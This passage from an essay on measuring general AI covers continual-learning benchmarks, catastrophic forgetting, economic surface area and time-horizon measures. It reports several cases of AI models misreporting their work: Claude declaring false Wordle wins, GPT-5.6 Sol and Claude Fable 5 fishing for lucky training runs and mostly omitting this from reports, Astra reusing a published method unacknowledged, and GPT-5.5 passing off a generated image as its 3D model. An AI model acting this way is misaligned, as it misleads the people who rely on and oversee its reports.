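| Learner | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 90% |

A critic who looks only at the first attempt will prefer the non-learner, which is three times as likely to succeed. Checking for at least one success in five attempts doesn't help much, because the non-learner manages that about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵) and the learner about 99%. AI developers often report results this way, under names such as "pass@5", and on that measure a system that learns nothing can look nearly as good as one that learns a lot.

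By the sixth attempt, the non-learner still has a 30% chance of success, while the learner has become reliable. Over the next 20 tasks, the non-learner would succeed about 6 times and the learner about 18. Anyone hiring one of them for a year would want the learner, despite its worse start.

The objection that people also fail at first is a good reason not to require machines to succeed at the first attempt, but it doesn't justify a system that never improves. We should compare how quickly people and machines improve with the same feedback.

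A test of this kind has to include many tasks, because luck can greatly distort the results of a single run of six attempts. The tasks must also be hard enough at the start to leave room for improvement. A model that succeeds 95% of the time from the beginning would get about the same results whether it was an excellent learner or had learned everything in training. Testers can partly distinguish these cases by running the same model with and without its record of earlier attempts. If it does equally well either way, it isn't learning from the attempts. The two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups come close to this comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 percentage points from keeping its reasoning, so it was clearly using something it had worked out during the game.

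The ARC-AGI-3 score combines a model's initial knowledge with how fast it learns, so it doesn't measure the rate of improvement separately. A model that guesses the rules of a game on sight gets the same excellent score as one that starts with the wrong idea and corrects it within a few moves.

For some tasks, such as landing a passenger plane, it is reasonable to demand success at the first attempt. People prepare for these tasks by practicing where failure does little harm, in a simulator or beside an instructor, and a machine could do the same. But then we are judging the whole course of training, so we are again measuring how fast the learner improves and how good it finally gets.

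### What the games leave out

A model that does very well on ARC-AGI-3 may still do poorly at paid work. As EconoTimes noted in an October 2026 article, GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score doesn't settle whether the model meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which is about economically valuable work. OpenAI had published no result for the model on GDPval, the company's test of office tasks.

The games differ from jobs in ways that favour quick learners with short memories. Most take a person only a few minutes to finish. The player knows at once when a level is complete, whereas a manager may wait a year to find out whether a hiring decision was right. The games also involve no words or other people, which makes the test fairer across languages and cultures. In an office, however, people learn mostly by talking to colleagues and reading what they wrote.

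Cost matters in a job but hardly affects the score, so a system can match a person's number of moves at a much higher price. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 private games, or around $340 a game. The foundation paid its human players less than $21 for each game they tried, even if they solved it. Prices for a given level of ability usually fall quickly, so this comparison will soon be out of date.

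According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new combinations of known ones. That could reveal another weakness, but it wouldn't by itself make the test more like a job. Employees are expected to remember what went wrong months earlier, while each ARC game starts afresh and nothing a model learns in one has to be useful in the next.

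## Tests of whether AI systems improve with experience on the job

People usually become faster and more reliable during their first year in a job, partly because they learn things specific to that workplace. METR roughly measured this effect in 2025 while checking its measurements of AI time horizons. It paid outside contractors to fix a handful of problems in its own code that its staff had already fixed. The contractors were skilled programmers but new to the code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who regularly worked on it. AI agents' results on these problems fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's, which suggests that a time horizon reflects how long tasks take a capable newcomer.

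The ratio comes from very few tasks at one organisation, and experience may not explain all of it. The maintainers had probably thought about some of the problems before they started work, and the two groups may have differed in skill. The ratio also depends on the length of the task. If a newcomer needs an hour to find their way around the code, a five-minute fix takes 65 minutes, or 13 times as long, but a ten-hour project takes 11 hours, which is only 10% longer. METR also didn't follow the contractors over time, so we don't know how quickly they would have caught up. Still, a factor of five on short tasks is large, and an AI system that learned on the job might gain something similar.

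### How to test for learning

A tester could start by checking what a system remembers, but this doesn't show that the system has improved. A model may answer correctly that a firm records prices in cents and still fail to convert them in its next report. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) separates checks on retrieval from evidence that a system's later behaviour improved.

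To get that evidence, the tester needs a sequence of related tasks, feedback along the way, and something useful to learn that the system couldn't have known beforehand. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six such sequences, each reviewed by experts in its field. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The column for verified purchases is unhelpfully named "vrf", and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of these queries left unused. An agent that works out these oddities early needs far fewer queries later. Halfway through, the tables are renamed and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

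Rising scores wouldn't prove that the agent had learned, because the later questions might be easier. Asawa and colleagues therefore run the same system again with an empty memory for every question. They subtract these scores from the scores with memory, and divide by the room for improvement:

gain = (average with memory − average without) / (best possible average − average without)

Suppose a system saves 40% of its queries when it starts each question without its history and 55% when it keeps its history, and the best possible score is 100%. Its gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. No learner could reach 100% in this example, because every learner has to use some queries to find out how the database works.

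Testers can use the same control to measure transfer, which is how much experience with one kind of task helps with another. Suppose an agent has handled a shop's refunds for a month and then gets its first dispute with a supplier. If it handles the dispute better than a copy without the month's memories, some of its experience has transferred. To measure forgetting, the tester has to give the agent refunds again after a month of disputes and compare the results with the earlier ones.

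### Why new learning can erase old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is the main reason developers don't update a model's weights after every task. It happens because the same weights serve many skills. Researchers had observed it in neural networks by 1989, according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026).

A model with two weights, a and b, can lose its ability to do one task when it is trained on another. Suppose its answer to Task 1 is a + b, and the right answer is 2. Its answer to Task 2 is a, and the right answer is 3. The model starts with a = 1 and b = 1, so it gets Task 1 right. Training on Task 2 alone raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1, because b has no effect on the answer to Task 2. The model now answers 4 on Task 1. It had enough capacity for both tasks, since a = 3 and b = −1 would have given the right answer to each, but training on Task 2 did not push b towards −1.

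The most direct remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which researchers call replay. In the tiny model, this leads to the solution that works for both tasks. Another remedy is to penalise changes to weights that mattered before:

loss = loss on the new task + (λ / 2) · Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's old value, Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old skills. The penalty works well if the old and new tasks depend on different weights. In the tiny model, both tasks depend on a, so the penalty stops a between 1 and 3, and both answers are wrong. Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones for each new task, but then something has to choose the right set when a task comes in.

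Periodic retraining is replay on a large scale. A developer can mix new material with a broad sample of the old and test the result before release. This controls forgetting, but the model then learns only every few weeks or months.

Notes and retrieval leave the weights alone, so a new lesson can't damage what the model already knows. A firm can also give its notes to next year's model, whereas it would lose any changes to this year's weights. But old and new lessons can still interfere with each other in the context window. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rule that an agent learned while repairing code that mishandled boundary cases. If the rule goes into a shared memory, it may later appear in the prompts for unrelated tasks, such as sorting. The paper therefore measures each new lesson's effect on its own family of tasks and on others.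 Notes can also go out of date, for example when someone renames the tables in a database, and an agent that relies on outdated notes may do worse than one with no memory.

### An early result from Wordle

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements tested early agents on word and quiz games. In *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025) had Claude play 63 daily Wordle puzzles between November 2024 and January 2025. A Wordle player has six tries to guess a five-letter word, and after each guess coloured tiles show which letters are right. Claude operated the website itself, using screenshots.

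Claude solved 17 puzzles, recognised that it had lost 4, and wrongly announced a win in the other 42. In one game it typed WALK and then began its next guess without deleting the letters, which left WALKM on the board. The game ignored everything Claude tried after that, but Claude declared that it had won with HAPPY. Perez-Cruz and Shin concluded that such agents lacked the awareness to learn from their mistakes.

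Much of the trouble came from reading the screen and typing. A chatbot version of Claude, which got detailed instructions and a clean picture of the board, solved 34 of the same puzzles, though it still announced 16 false wins. OpenAI's o1 played very well when it got accurate feedback about the colours. Like ARC-AGI-3, the study tested whether an agent uses feedback within a single game. It didn't test whether Claude played better in January than in November, since Claude kept nothing from one day to the next.

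Two recent results show newer models playing games much better than older ones, but a newer model can do that without getting any better from one game to the next. GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which required it to notice failed moves and change course in games it had never seen. The research group Epoch AI reports that models went within months from barely being able to win Slay the Spire, a strategy card game, to winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

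### What agents gain from keeping their history

Continual Learning Bench, the set of six sequences with the database task, has the best controls of the recent tests. It contains 301 tasks, an average of about 50 per sequence, according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times, varying the order of the tasks. The table gives some of their results from the first half of 2026.

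| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in the context window | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which compresses long histories | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notes it wrote itself | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which stores and retrieves facts automatically | 20.2% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in the context window | 20.1% | $18 |
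| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons | 8.6% | $63 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notes it wrote itself | 7.8% | $14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notes it wrote itself | 9.4% | $13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole history in the context window | 6.2% | $15 |

All these systems did better with their history than without it, so models with fixed weights can learn something from experience. But even the best one captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues emphasise that keeping everything in the context window beat systems designed to manage memory. That holds for Claude and for most of the GPT-5.4 systems, but Mem0 matched the full history with GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more from notes than from the full history. Many of the differences are also smaller than the margins of error.

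The average combines very different results from the six sequences. Claude Code gained 65% in sales forecasting and 44% in the database task. The best system overall gained almost nothing in poker, in adapting to an unfamiliar codebase, or in a set of disease studies. The disease studies contain the kind of misleading correlations that epidemiologists have to watch for, and the agents apparently relied on them.

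Some of the successes required little more than keeping track of earlier observations. In one sequence, an agent receives 90 radio scans and has to report which channels are in use. Transmitters go silent for long periods, so the agent has to keep listing those it heard earlier. A copy of the agent that sees only the latest scan will miss the silent ones. Remembering them is useful, but it falls far short of the editor's sense of an audience that Patel had in mind.

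Asawa and colleagues also split each gain between the first task after the environment changed, where only older knowledge could help, and the tasks that followed, where the system could adapt to the new conditions. Claude with its own notes did best on the first task after a change. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing there, so nearly all of its improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. An employer whose procedures change every few months might prefer Claude with notes, even though its overall gain is lower.

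Some smaller experiments report larger benefits. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights stored verdicts on its work and later corrections. Using Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could search only a fixed collection of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. The control is sensible because it separates the value of new experience from the value of having documents to search. But retrying a task after receiving a correction is easier than applying the correction to a new task, and a ratio of 2.6 could mean a rise from 5% to 13% or from 30% to 78%.

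*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) tested models on new but related tasks. After two rounds of feedback saved to files, the models did at least as well as when they criticised and revised their own answers every time. The test used only 15 examples per model, in sequences of three, which is enough to show that the method can work but not how far the improvement extends.

### Thirty games without improvement

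Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests models on a task with much more to learn, the opening part of Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game about exploring a wilderness. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played it 30 times. They had the rulebook, a list of all the cards and a map, and they could take notes. Epoch AI told them that only the last 20% of their games would count, which gave them a reason to experiment in the earlier ones.

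None of the models improved. An expert human scored 20 out of 21, and the models stayed far below that throughout. They were especially bad at avoiding "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck runs out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, and a player making random moves lost 3.5. So the two models got about 8 rounds a day, compared with the expert's 15.

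The models also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each game, and the strongest decks can score perhaps twice as much as the weakest. Even a coarse classification gives 32 types of deck, but each model used one type in at least half of its practice games. Even with a good memory, a model can't learn that another deck is better if it never tries it. Gemini also rushed through several practice games to reach the ones that counted.

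When Epoch AI gave the models an expert's strategy guide, they reached only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives than they had in a shorter version of the test. So the models took poor notes and also struggled to act on good ones. A later, more detailed guide helped more.

The comparison with people is weak. The expert's score comes from one very experienced player's memory of a recent game, and Epoch AI only guesses that beginners would score between 0 and 8. Nobody had measured how fast ordinary people improve over 30 games, so we can't tell how unusual it is to show no improvement. Still, it would be odd for an interested adult to spend 60 hours or more on a game without getting better.

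By October, GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. This disproved the claim that models always do badly at the game, but it doesn't settle whether they learn from playing it, because a clever player could spot such a card by reading the list before the first game. A graph of Astra's scores by game would help to settle this, since perfect scores from the start would mean that practice played no part.

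### A ladder of professional assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to real jobs. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks in fields such as law, finance and engineering, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an agent maintains an open-source processor design. It compares two versions, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and any it doesn't reach count as failures. It keeps its notes and saved skills through all 120 tasks, while the model's weights stay fixed.

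The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the assignments when it could submit each one once. In a second run, it passed 47.7% when it could resubmit once after a failure, with a hint about what was wrong. It finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median system gained 5.3 percentage points from the hint and extra attempt.

The main results include no copy of an agent with its memory reset, so low scores don't show that agents failed to learn. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that this comparison would be needed to measure the value of experience from earlier tasks. The second run also gives agents both feedback and another attempt, and luck somewhat affects the scores in both runs. One system scored slightly lower in the run with hints, 10.0% against 11.3%.

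The grading is also very strict, because an assignment has 27 criteria on average and a system fails if it misses any one of them. A system that met 97% of the criteria, with its mistakes scattered at random, would pass only about 44% of assignments (0.97²⁷). A manager would probably be happy with many of the reports that fail.

Pass rates on later assignments don't clearly show learning either. In the run with hints, Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments. Of the later assignments it attempted, it passed 66% at the second level, 69% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 70% at the fifth. Later assignments have more criteria, so steady pass rates could mean that experience was helping. But the agent reaches the later levels only in tasks that suit it, which would produce the same pattern without any learning.

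The software around the model, called a harness, affects the results. In the run with hints, the same six models passed an average of 28% of assignments with a harness called Hermes-Agent and 17% with another called OpenClaw. Better memory handling may explain part of the gap, but the two harnesses differ in many other ways.

### Inventing a training method

A research project also requires learning from experience, since a researcher tries something, looks at the result and decides what to do next. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each to invent a way of training language models that improved on a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, equivalent to running one chip for 125 days, and no internet access.

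Epoch AI compared the two models' results with a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the method, which addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinarily, a long attempt earns a single score. If a program crashes, the score doesn't show which line was at fault, though the error message often does. The new method shows the model its failed attempt together with the error message and calculates the probability the model now gives each token. It then trains the model to give those probabilities without seeing the message. This gives the model feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole attempt.

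Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, while Fable's failed to improve on the existing method. Sol's figure would be 35% without an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. The method seems to have been adapted from existing ones. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If results vary by about one point from run to run, the best of ten will typically be 1.5 points above average even if the new method has no effect. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Counting lucky runs as progress resembles the false victories at Wordle. It's a serious fault in a learner, because an agent that records a lucky result as a discovery will build on it later.

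The test doesn't separate learning from invention. A model could learn a lot from its experiments without having a good idea, or have a good idea early and learn nothing. To isolate learning, Epoch AI would have needed to compare each model's later proposals with its earlier ones, or with proposals from a copy of the model that couldn't see its previous results.

A follow-up tested carrying out an idea separately from inventing one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in training, and Fable 5 got the text of the paper in another trial. None of the three matched the original result, so a lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it.

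The standard of comparison was also high, because Epoch AI picked a human project that had succeeded, and most research projects don't succeed. If one in ten projects by good researchers led to an improvement of this size, two people given one project each would both fail 81% of the time. The result is good evidence that these two models couldn't reliably invent such methods, but much weaker evidence of how they compare with a typical researcher.

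Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI, found more progress on a narrower problem. It had AI agents spend up to nine days trying to train a small language model in fewer steps. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but all the techniques that worked resembled published ones. Each experiment on this task produces a clear number, so an agent can make progress by keeping whatever changes lower it.

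### Whether notes and long context count as learning

Most definitions of AGI don't depend on where a system stores what it learns. OpenAI's charter and Hassabis's definition are based on the work a system can do, so notes count to the extent that they help with that work. "Levels of AGI" lists learning new skills as a task, and an agent that learns them through notes has done that task. Nilsson's test, in which a system has to hold down a job after being taught it, and Legg and Hutter's formula, which counts only the rewards an agent collects, also allow learning through notes.

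Wang and Xu can count notes if they are part of the system. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how fast the system adapts. Chollet would also consider how much experience the system needed. A system that played thirty games without improving would get no credit, while one that learned a database's oddities from a few queries would get a good deal of credit.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard notes and long contexts as workarounds, even if an agent with good notes could pass their memory tests. Herd would accept both as kinds of memory but would still want gradual learning and learning from reward.

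In Continual Learning Bench, the agents with a full history kept it for the whole sequence, so their improvement was real by any of these standards that depend on results. The improvement would not count as continual learning if the agents started the next customer's session with an empty context window.

### From dozens of tasks to months of work

All these tests are short compared with a job, where six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. The 30 games of Earthborne Rangers would take a person 60 to 120 hours. Opus 5 averaged half an hour on each five-part task in *Continual Learning Exam*.

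Short tests can miss problems that build up slowly. Suppose an agent adds five rules a week to its notes and one in twenty is wrong. A two-week trial will probably include at most one bad rule, but after six months the notes will contain 130 rules, six or seven of them wrong. If the agent also checks and corrects its notes, they may instead become more valuable every month. A gain of 25% over 50 tasks could be followed by either outcome.

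Testers also give clearer feedback than most workplaces do. A grader applies the same standard throughout, whereas an employee may get opposite advice from two managers and have to decide which to learn from. Test designers also have to choose tasks where experience helps, since otherwise they couldn't detect learning, so the gains may be larger than in a job where experience rarely helps.

A better test would put two copies of an agent in the same job for six months and erase one copy's memory every evening. Newcomers and experienced staff could do some of the same assignments, to show how much of METR's 5-to-18-fold gap between them the agent with a memory had closed. Such a test would be expensive, and developers would probably replace the model several times before it ended. The testers would then have to choose between giving the old notes to the new model, as an employer would, and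 finishing the experiment with an outdated one.

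## Measuring AI by how much of the economy's work it can do

Some people would rather track how much paid work AI can do than ask whether an AI system is general. One version of this idea came from a reader of *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, in which Millidge doubted that developers could cover human skills one by one at a reasonable cost. The reader replied that AI companies are already building a pipeline to do this, in which they identify valuable skills their models lack, collect training data or build practice environments for those skills, and include them in the next big training run.

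The reader accepted that the result wouldn't be AGI, since it would learn much less efficiently than a brain. But the pipeline might still automate most jobs within a decade or so, and then automate new jobs as they appeared. Any one system in it could be an expert system in the broad sense, with skills that specialists helped build in beforehand. The important measure is how much of the economy's work these systems can do together, and how fast that amount grows.

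### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, had described something similar in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He called it Comprehensive AI Services, where each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. In his account, developers keep adding services until they cover practically everything people want done. One of these services is the development of new ones, so AI research becomes automated piece by piece.

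Drexler thought that progress could become extremely fast without a single self-improving agent that has its own long-term goals. He was arguing against a common picture in which such an agent suddenly overtakes everyone. Critics replied that some work, such as running a company, mixes so many skills over such a long time that a single agent would do it better, so customers would buy that agent.

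Developers built something in between. A language model uses the same weights for translation, programming and law, which is less like a collection of services than Drexler expected, but companies sell it as many separate products for bounded tasks. A measure based on work done gives the same score whether one model or a thousand programs do the work, so the ten thousand separate programs that would have defeated the purpose of Nilsson's employment test would get a full score.

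### Economic surface area

We can call the proposed quantity economic surface area and define it as a fraction:

economic surface area = wages paid for tasks that AI can do acceptably at lower total cost / wages paid for all tasks

Suppose a small firm spends $600,000 a year on drafting, $300,000 on meeting clients and $100,000 on filing. If AI can do the drafting and filing acceptably for less than the firm now pays, AI's surface area in that firm is 70%.

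The total cost of using AI for a task includes running the model, usually having someone check the work, and having someone redo it if it's bad. For example, a task might cost $50 by hand, while AI attempts it for $2 and fails 20% of the time. Having a person redo the failures adds an average of 0.2 × $50, or $10. If checking an attempt costs $10, the expected total is 2 + 10 + 10 = $22, which is less than $50, so the task counts. If checking costs $40, perhaps because the checker has to repeat most of the research, the total is $52, and the task doesn't count.

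In general, a task counts if

c + v < p · h

where c is the cost of the AI's attempt, v the cost of checking (or verifying) it, p the chance that the work is acceptable, and h the cost of doing the task by hand. In this example p · h is $40, so the task counts as long as checking costs less than $38. The rule explains why people can profitably use quite unreliable systems for some kinds of work. A program that finds a valid proof one time in ten is worth running if a computer can check proofs for almost nothing. A system that gives good legal advice 80% of the time may not be, if only a lawyer who has read the whole file can tell which 80%.

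The formula holds only if the checker catches every failure. If the $10 check misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs the firm $2,000, the expected total rises from $22 to $61. An employer would need to know both how common failures are and how bad they are.

On an evenly spaced scale, one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has this property. Surface area is evenly spaced in dollars, since a rise from 10% to 20% always covers the same amount of wages as a rise from 20% to 30%. But the second rise may require a far greater technical advance, so surface area measures the reach of AI's abilities and isn't the evenly spaced scale of ability that Lewis was looking for.

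### Tests on samples of paid work

Nobody has measured economic surface area directly. Doing so would require a list of all paid tasks with their wages, a trial of AI on a sample of each, and the cost of checking the results. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such a trial. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied its 1,320 tasks, which cover 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. The tasks include writing a legal brief and drawing up a nursing care plan, and take an expert about seven hours on average. Graders from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

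In the original results, the graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test, made up of projects that clients bought from freelancers in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture, video and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the 240 projects cover 23 fields, and professionals spent over 6,000 hours on them and earned more than $140,000. An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human judges then decide whether the client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's.

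When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) introduced its test, the best agent automated only 2.5% of the projects. The six projects it automated were cheap, worth about $1,700 together, or 1.2% of the total value. Economic surface area weights tasks by wages, so it would use the 1.2% figure.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, by July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The rise came partly from better models, but the testers also gave the agents over 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent reviewed every draft as a demanding client would, and the first revised its work until the reviewer approved it or the money ran out.

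Either test is more informative if we put its results into the formula. OpenAI's researchers estimated that a GDPval task cost $361 when a person did it, and that assessing an AI's attempt took $86 of an expert's time. Running the model cost less than a dollar. In the Remote Labor Index, the average project paid about $583, and the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project.

| Case | By hand | AI attempt | Check | Acceptable | Expected total with AI |
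|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented task, easy check | $50 | $2 | $10 | 80% | $22 |
| Invented task, hard check | $50 | $2 | $40 | 80% | $52 |
| GDPval, GPT-5 (2025) | $361 | $1 | $86 | 39% | $307 |
| GDPval at GPT-5.4's rate | $361 | $1 | $86 | 83% | $148 |
| Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 | $583 | up to $150 | not known | 15.8% | up to $641 plus the check |

Per attempt, GPT-5 was hundreds of times cheaper than a professional, but it would have cut the total cost by only about 15%. With GPT-5.4's success rate and the other costs unchanged, the saving would be almost 60%, and most of the remaining cost would be the expert's time spent checking.

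Fable 5 might have cost more than it saved on the average freelance project, even if checking its work had been free, but its surface area in freelance work could still have been above zero. If it succeeded on most projects of one kind and almost none of the others, clients would use it only for that kind, and only those wages would count. The measured surface area therefore depends on how finely researchers divide up the work, and an average over 240 mixed projects is too coarse to show this.

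Both tests use a stricter standard than many employers would, since a report can be slightly worse than a professional's and still be acceptable. But both also give the AI a complete brief, while most professionals spend part of the week finding out what the task is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions.

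Researchers are also limited by how much work they can check. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them, and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on earlier models. The judge then put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, almost three times the figure from human judges. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model. The picture came from an image generator, and the actual model was a crude, untextured shape. A judge would have had to operate the 3D software to notice. The AI judge was useful for comparing models, since it ranked them in nearly the right order, but an employer who relied on it would have accepted a lot of bad work.

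### What time horizons add

METR's time horizons use the length of a task instead of its wages. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, have an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to the agent's successes, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A simple form of the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = H the chance is 50%. With b = 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 6¾ hours. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

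The trend in AI time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may also not be equally difficult at every length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

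AI's time horizon on software tasks doesn't measure how much of the economy's work it can do. METR (2026) notes that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In the Remote Labor Index, longer projects weren't harder for AI. Agents couldn't transcribe music that a skilled person can transcribe quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, since a program can score most of them. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments.

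*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two kinds of evidence on how long a task AI can complete: extrapolations from benchmarks and data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes for its own research work, and 177 times Google's estimate. Differences in method may explain much of this gap, but probably not all of it.

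But an 80% standard can be very hard to meet on real work. Some tasks that researchers give an AI may be impossible, and nobody knows which until someone has tried them. If 15% are impossible, the AI has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it may manage only when the tasks are very short. The 80% and 50% thresholds also have no special economic meaning. Whether a 12-minute or a 12-hour task is worth giving to an AI depends on the cost of checking, as in the formula.

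### What AI could do, what people use it for and what it adds

Economic surface area measures how much of the economy's work AI could do. People may use AI for much less than that, and the work it does may add less to output than its share of tasks suggests.

The Iceberg Index, published in 2025 by researchers at MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, estimates the wage value of the skills that AI could technically perform. The researchers described 923 American occupations by the skills each requires, matched these with the abilities of more than 13,000 AI tools, and weighted the overlap by wages. The result was 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. This measure is very close in form to economic surface area, but the researchers didn't have any AI do the work, so the figure doesn't show whether the results would be acceptable or cheaper than a person's.

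GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the Iceberg Index all came out in the autumn of 2025 and covered much the same generation of AI, but they measured different things. GDPval measured how often professionals liked an AI's work on a well-defined office task (47.6%), the Remote Labor Index measured how often an AI could deliver an entire freelance project (2.5%), and the Iceberg Index measured how far AI's skills overlap with those used in jobs (11.7%). Each measure is reasonable, but anyone who quotes one of these figures as the share of work that AI can do has to say what it measures.

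Anthropic's Economic Index measures how people use Claude across occupations. The company classifies samples of conversations by the work task they resemble, using the US government's list of tasks for each job. In the first report, in February 2025, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations. By January 2026, with data from several reports combined, the figure was 49%. Two months later, Anthropic's economists compared this use with an earlier estimate of what language models could do. The estimate was that language models could in principle speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but people's use of Claude covered 33%.

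These data come from one company's customers. A student's request for help with an accounting exercise may count as use in accounting, and a task counts whether Claude does it well or badly. The index is still good evidence that people use AI for a wide range of work, and the gap between 94% and 33% is too large for student use to explain entirely.

### More code but not much more software

The best evidence on output comes from software, where developers have used AI the longest and keep records of every step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They measured how developers' activity changed after they started using AI tools, relative to similar developers. Coding activity, measured in saved sets of changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line, by 140%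 once developers added assistants they could chat with, and by 180% with agents that work on their own.

Much less of this reached users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the developers started 50% more projects and released 30% more software. More apps appeared in the app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match. The gap between code written and software released was especially wide for developers using conversational assistants, who wrote 741% more lines of code but finished only 20% more releases, according to Quartz (2026).

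People still had to decide what to build, review the code and approve the release. Demirer and colleagues put a number on this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, the scarcer kind sets the limit completely. Suppose for illustration that software needs coding, C, and human work such as review, R, in equal measure, and that both start at 1. A standard production formula with an elasticity of 0.25 is

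output = ( ½ C⁻³ + ½ R⁻³ )^(−1/3)

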